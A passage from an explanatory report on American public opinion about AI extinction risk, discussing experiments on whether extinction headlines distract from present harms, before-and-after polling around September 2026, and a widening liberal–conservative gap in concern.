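If the headlines had distracted people from present harms, these numbers should be negative. Only the 0.42 fall in perceived impact is, and it narrowly missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi adjusted for the number of tests. It also did not reappear in the third experiment, which had 4,800 participants instead of 3,000. The one clearly significant change was an increase of 0.18 in the first experiment. If reading about extinction changed people's view of present harms at all, it seems to have made them slightly more worried about AI in general.

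Participants thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones, but rated their impact about the same. Taken literally, this means the end of humanity would matter about as much as biased software or lost jobs. A ten-point scale has little room to show how much worse extinction would be, and participants may also have imagined something milder. Either way, the ratings are another reason not to assume that people answering questions about existential risk are picturing everyone's death.

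The experiments are a limited test of the distraction argument because participants could give every danger a high rating, whereas a legislature with time for one AI bill has to choose. Participants also answered right after reading a few headlines, not after years of news coverage. A review, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), concludes that the result counts against distraction in individuals but doesn't settle the effect on funding, regulation and political agendas. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make well-documented harms less visible. Testing that claim would require evidence about what legislators and funders do, such as how many hearings legislators hold on each danger before and after a prominent warning.

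### Did the news of September 2026 change people's minds?

Every autumn 2026 poll in the table came after Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic and Amodei's call for a slowdown. According to Lange, 69% of Americans had followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown. That news may explain the high figures, and the best test is to compare answers to the same question before and after it.

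| Question | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Will AI do more harm than good in your daily life? (Quinnipiac) | 55% (March) | 53% (September) |
| Is AI having a negative effect on society? (Reuters/Ipsos) | 36% (August) | 39% (September) |

Neither change is clearly larger than chance would produce. The Reuters/Ipsos poll in September had a margin of error of 3 percentage points, and the margin for a difference between two such polls is about 4. Opinion was also already fairly negative. In surveys by Pew Research Center (2026), the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in summer 2023, as ChatGPT became widely known, and was still 52% in June 2026. The share telling Gallup that AI does more harm than good rose from 31% in 2025 to 39% in 2026, but that increase came before September.

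These questions don't mention extinction, so the news could have changed opinions about extinction without changing the answers. When YouGov (2023) repeated its April 2023 question in November, the figure had fallen from 46% to 43%. MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* reports 36% for a similar question in late 2024. In early 2026, 41% told YouGov they were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race. By September, 44% of conservatives and 61% of liberals were concerned that AI would do so.

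Concern about extinction has therefore probably risen since 2024, but these polls can't show how much of the rise came in September. The break-in at Hugging Face had been in the news before then, and naming AI may bring to mind a specific danger that "a technology" doesn't. Hoes and Gilardi's headlines moved the average answer by only about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, although weeks of coverage might move it more.

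A real disaster could change opinion much faster than warnings do. The director of political data at the magazine The Argument, discussing its polling, pointed to the end of *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that had protected abortion rights in the United States. Polls had shown that overturning it would be unpopular, but not how badly it would hurt Republicans in the 2022 elections.

### Liberals and conservatives since 2023

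The clearest change is that liberals have become more worried. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned in 2023 that AI would end humanity. By September 2026, the share had risen 19 points among liberals and fallen one point among conservatives.

Other questions show a smaller gap. In the Politico poll, 70% of people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, compared with 60% of Donald Trump's voters. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the two groups were equally likely to call that outcome almost certain. Both groups include many moderates, which may explain why they differ less than liberals and conservatives do.

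Concern about AI had seemed largely non-partisan in 2025, when Clearer Thinking found that political views had no significant effect on people's overall concern across 16 issues. In YouGov's poll that August, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to put AI among the three most likely causes of extinction, by 18% to 12%. The limit of three choices may explain this gap. 56% of Democrats chose climate change, compared with only 12% of Republicans, so a Democrat who was just as worried about AI had less room to choose it.

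Trump has dismissed warnings about existential risk, and his supporters may have followed his lead. That might explain why conservatives' concern didn't rise with liberals', but not why liberals' concern rose. Liberals may have come to distrust AI companies more, or may be reacting against a president who wants to speed AI up. YouGov's figures for 2023 and 2026 can't distinguish between these explanations. Trump's voters don't all share his view of what to do. In the Politico poll, 44% of them wanted to pause AI development and 40% wanted it to continue.
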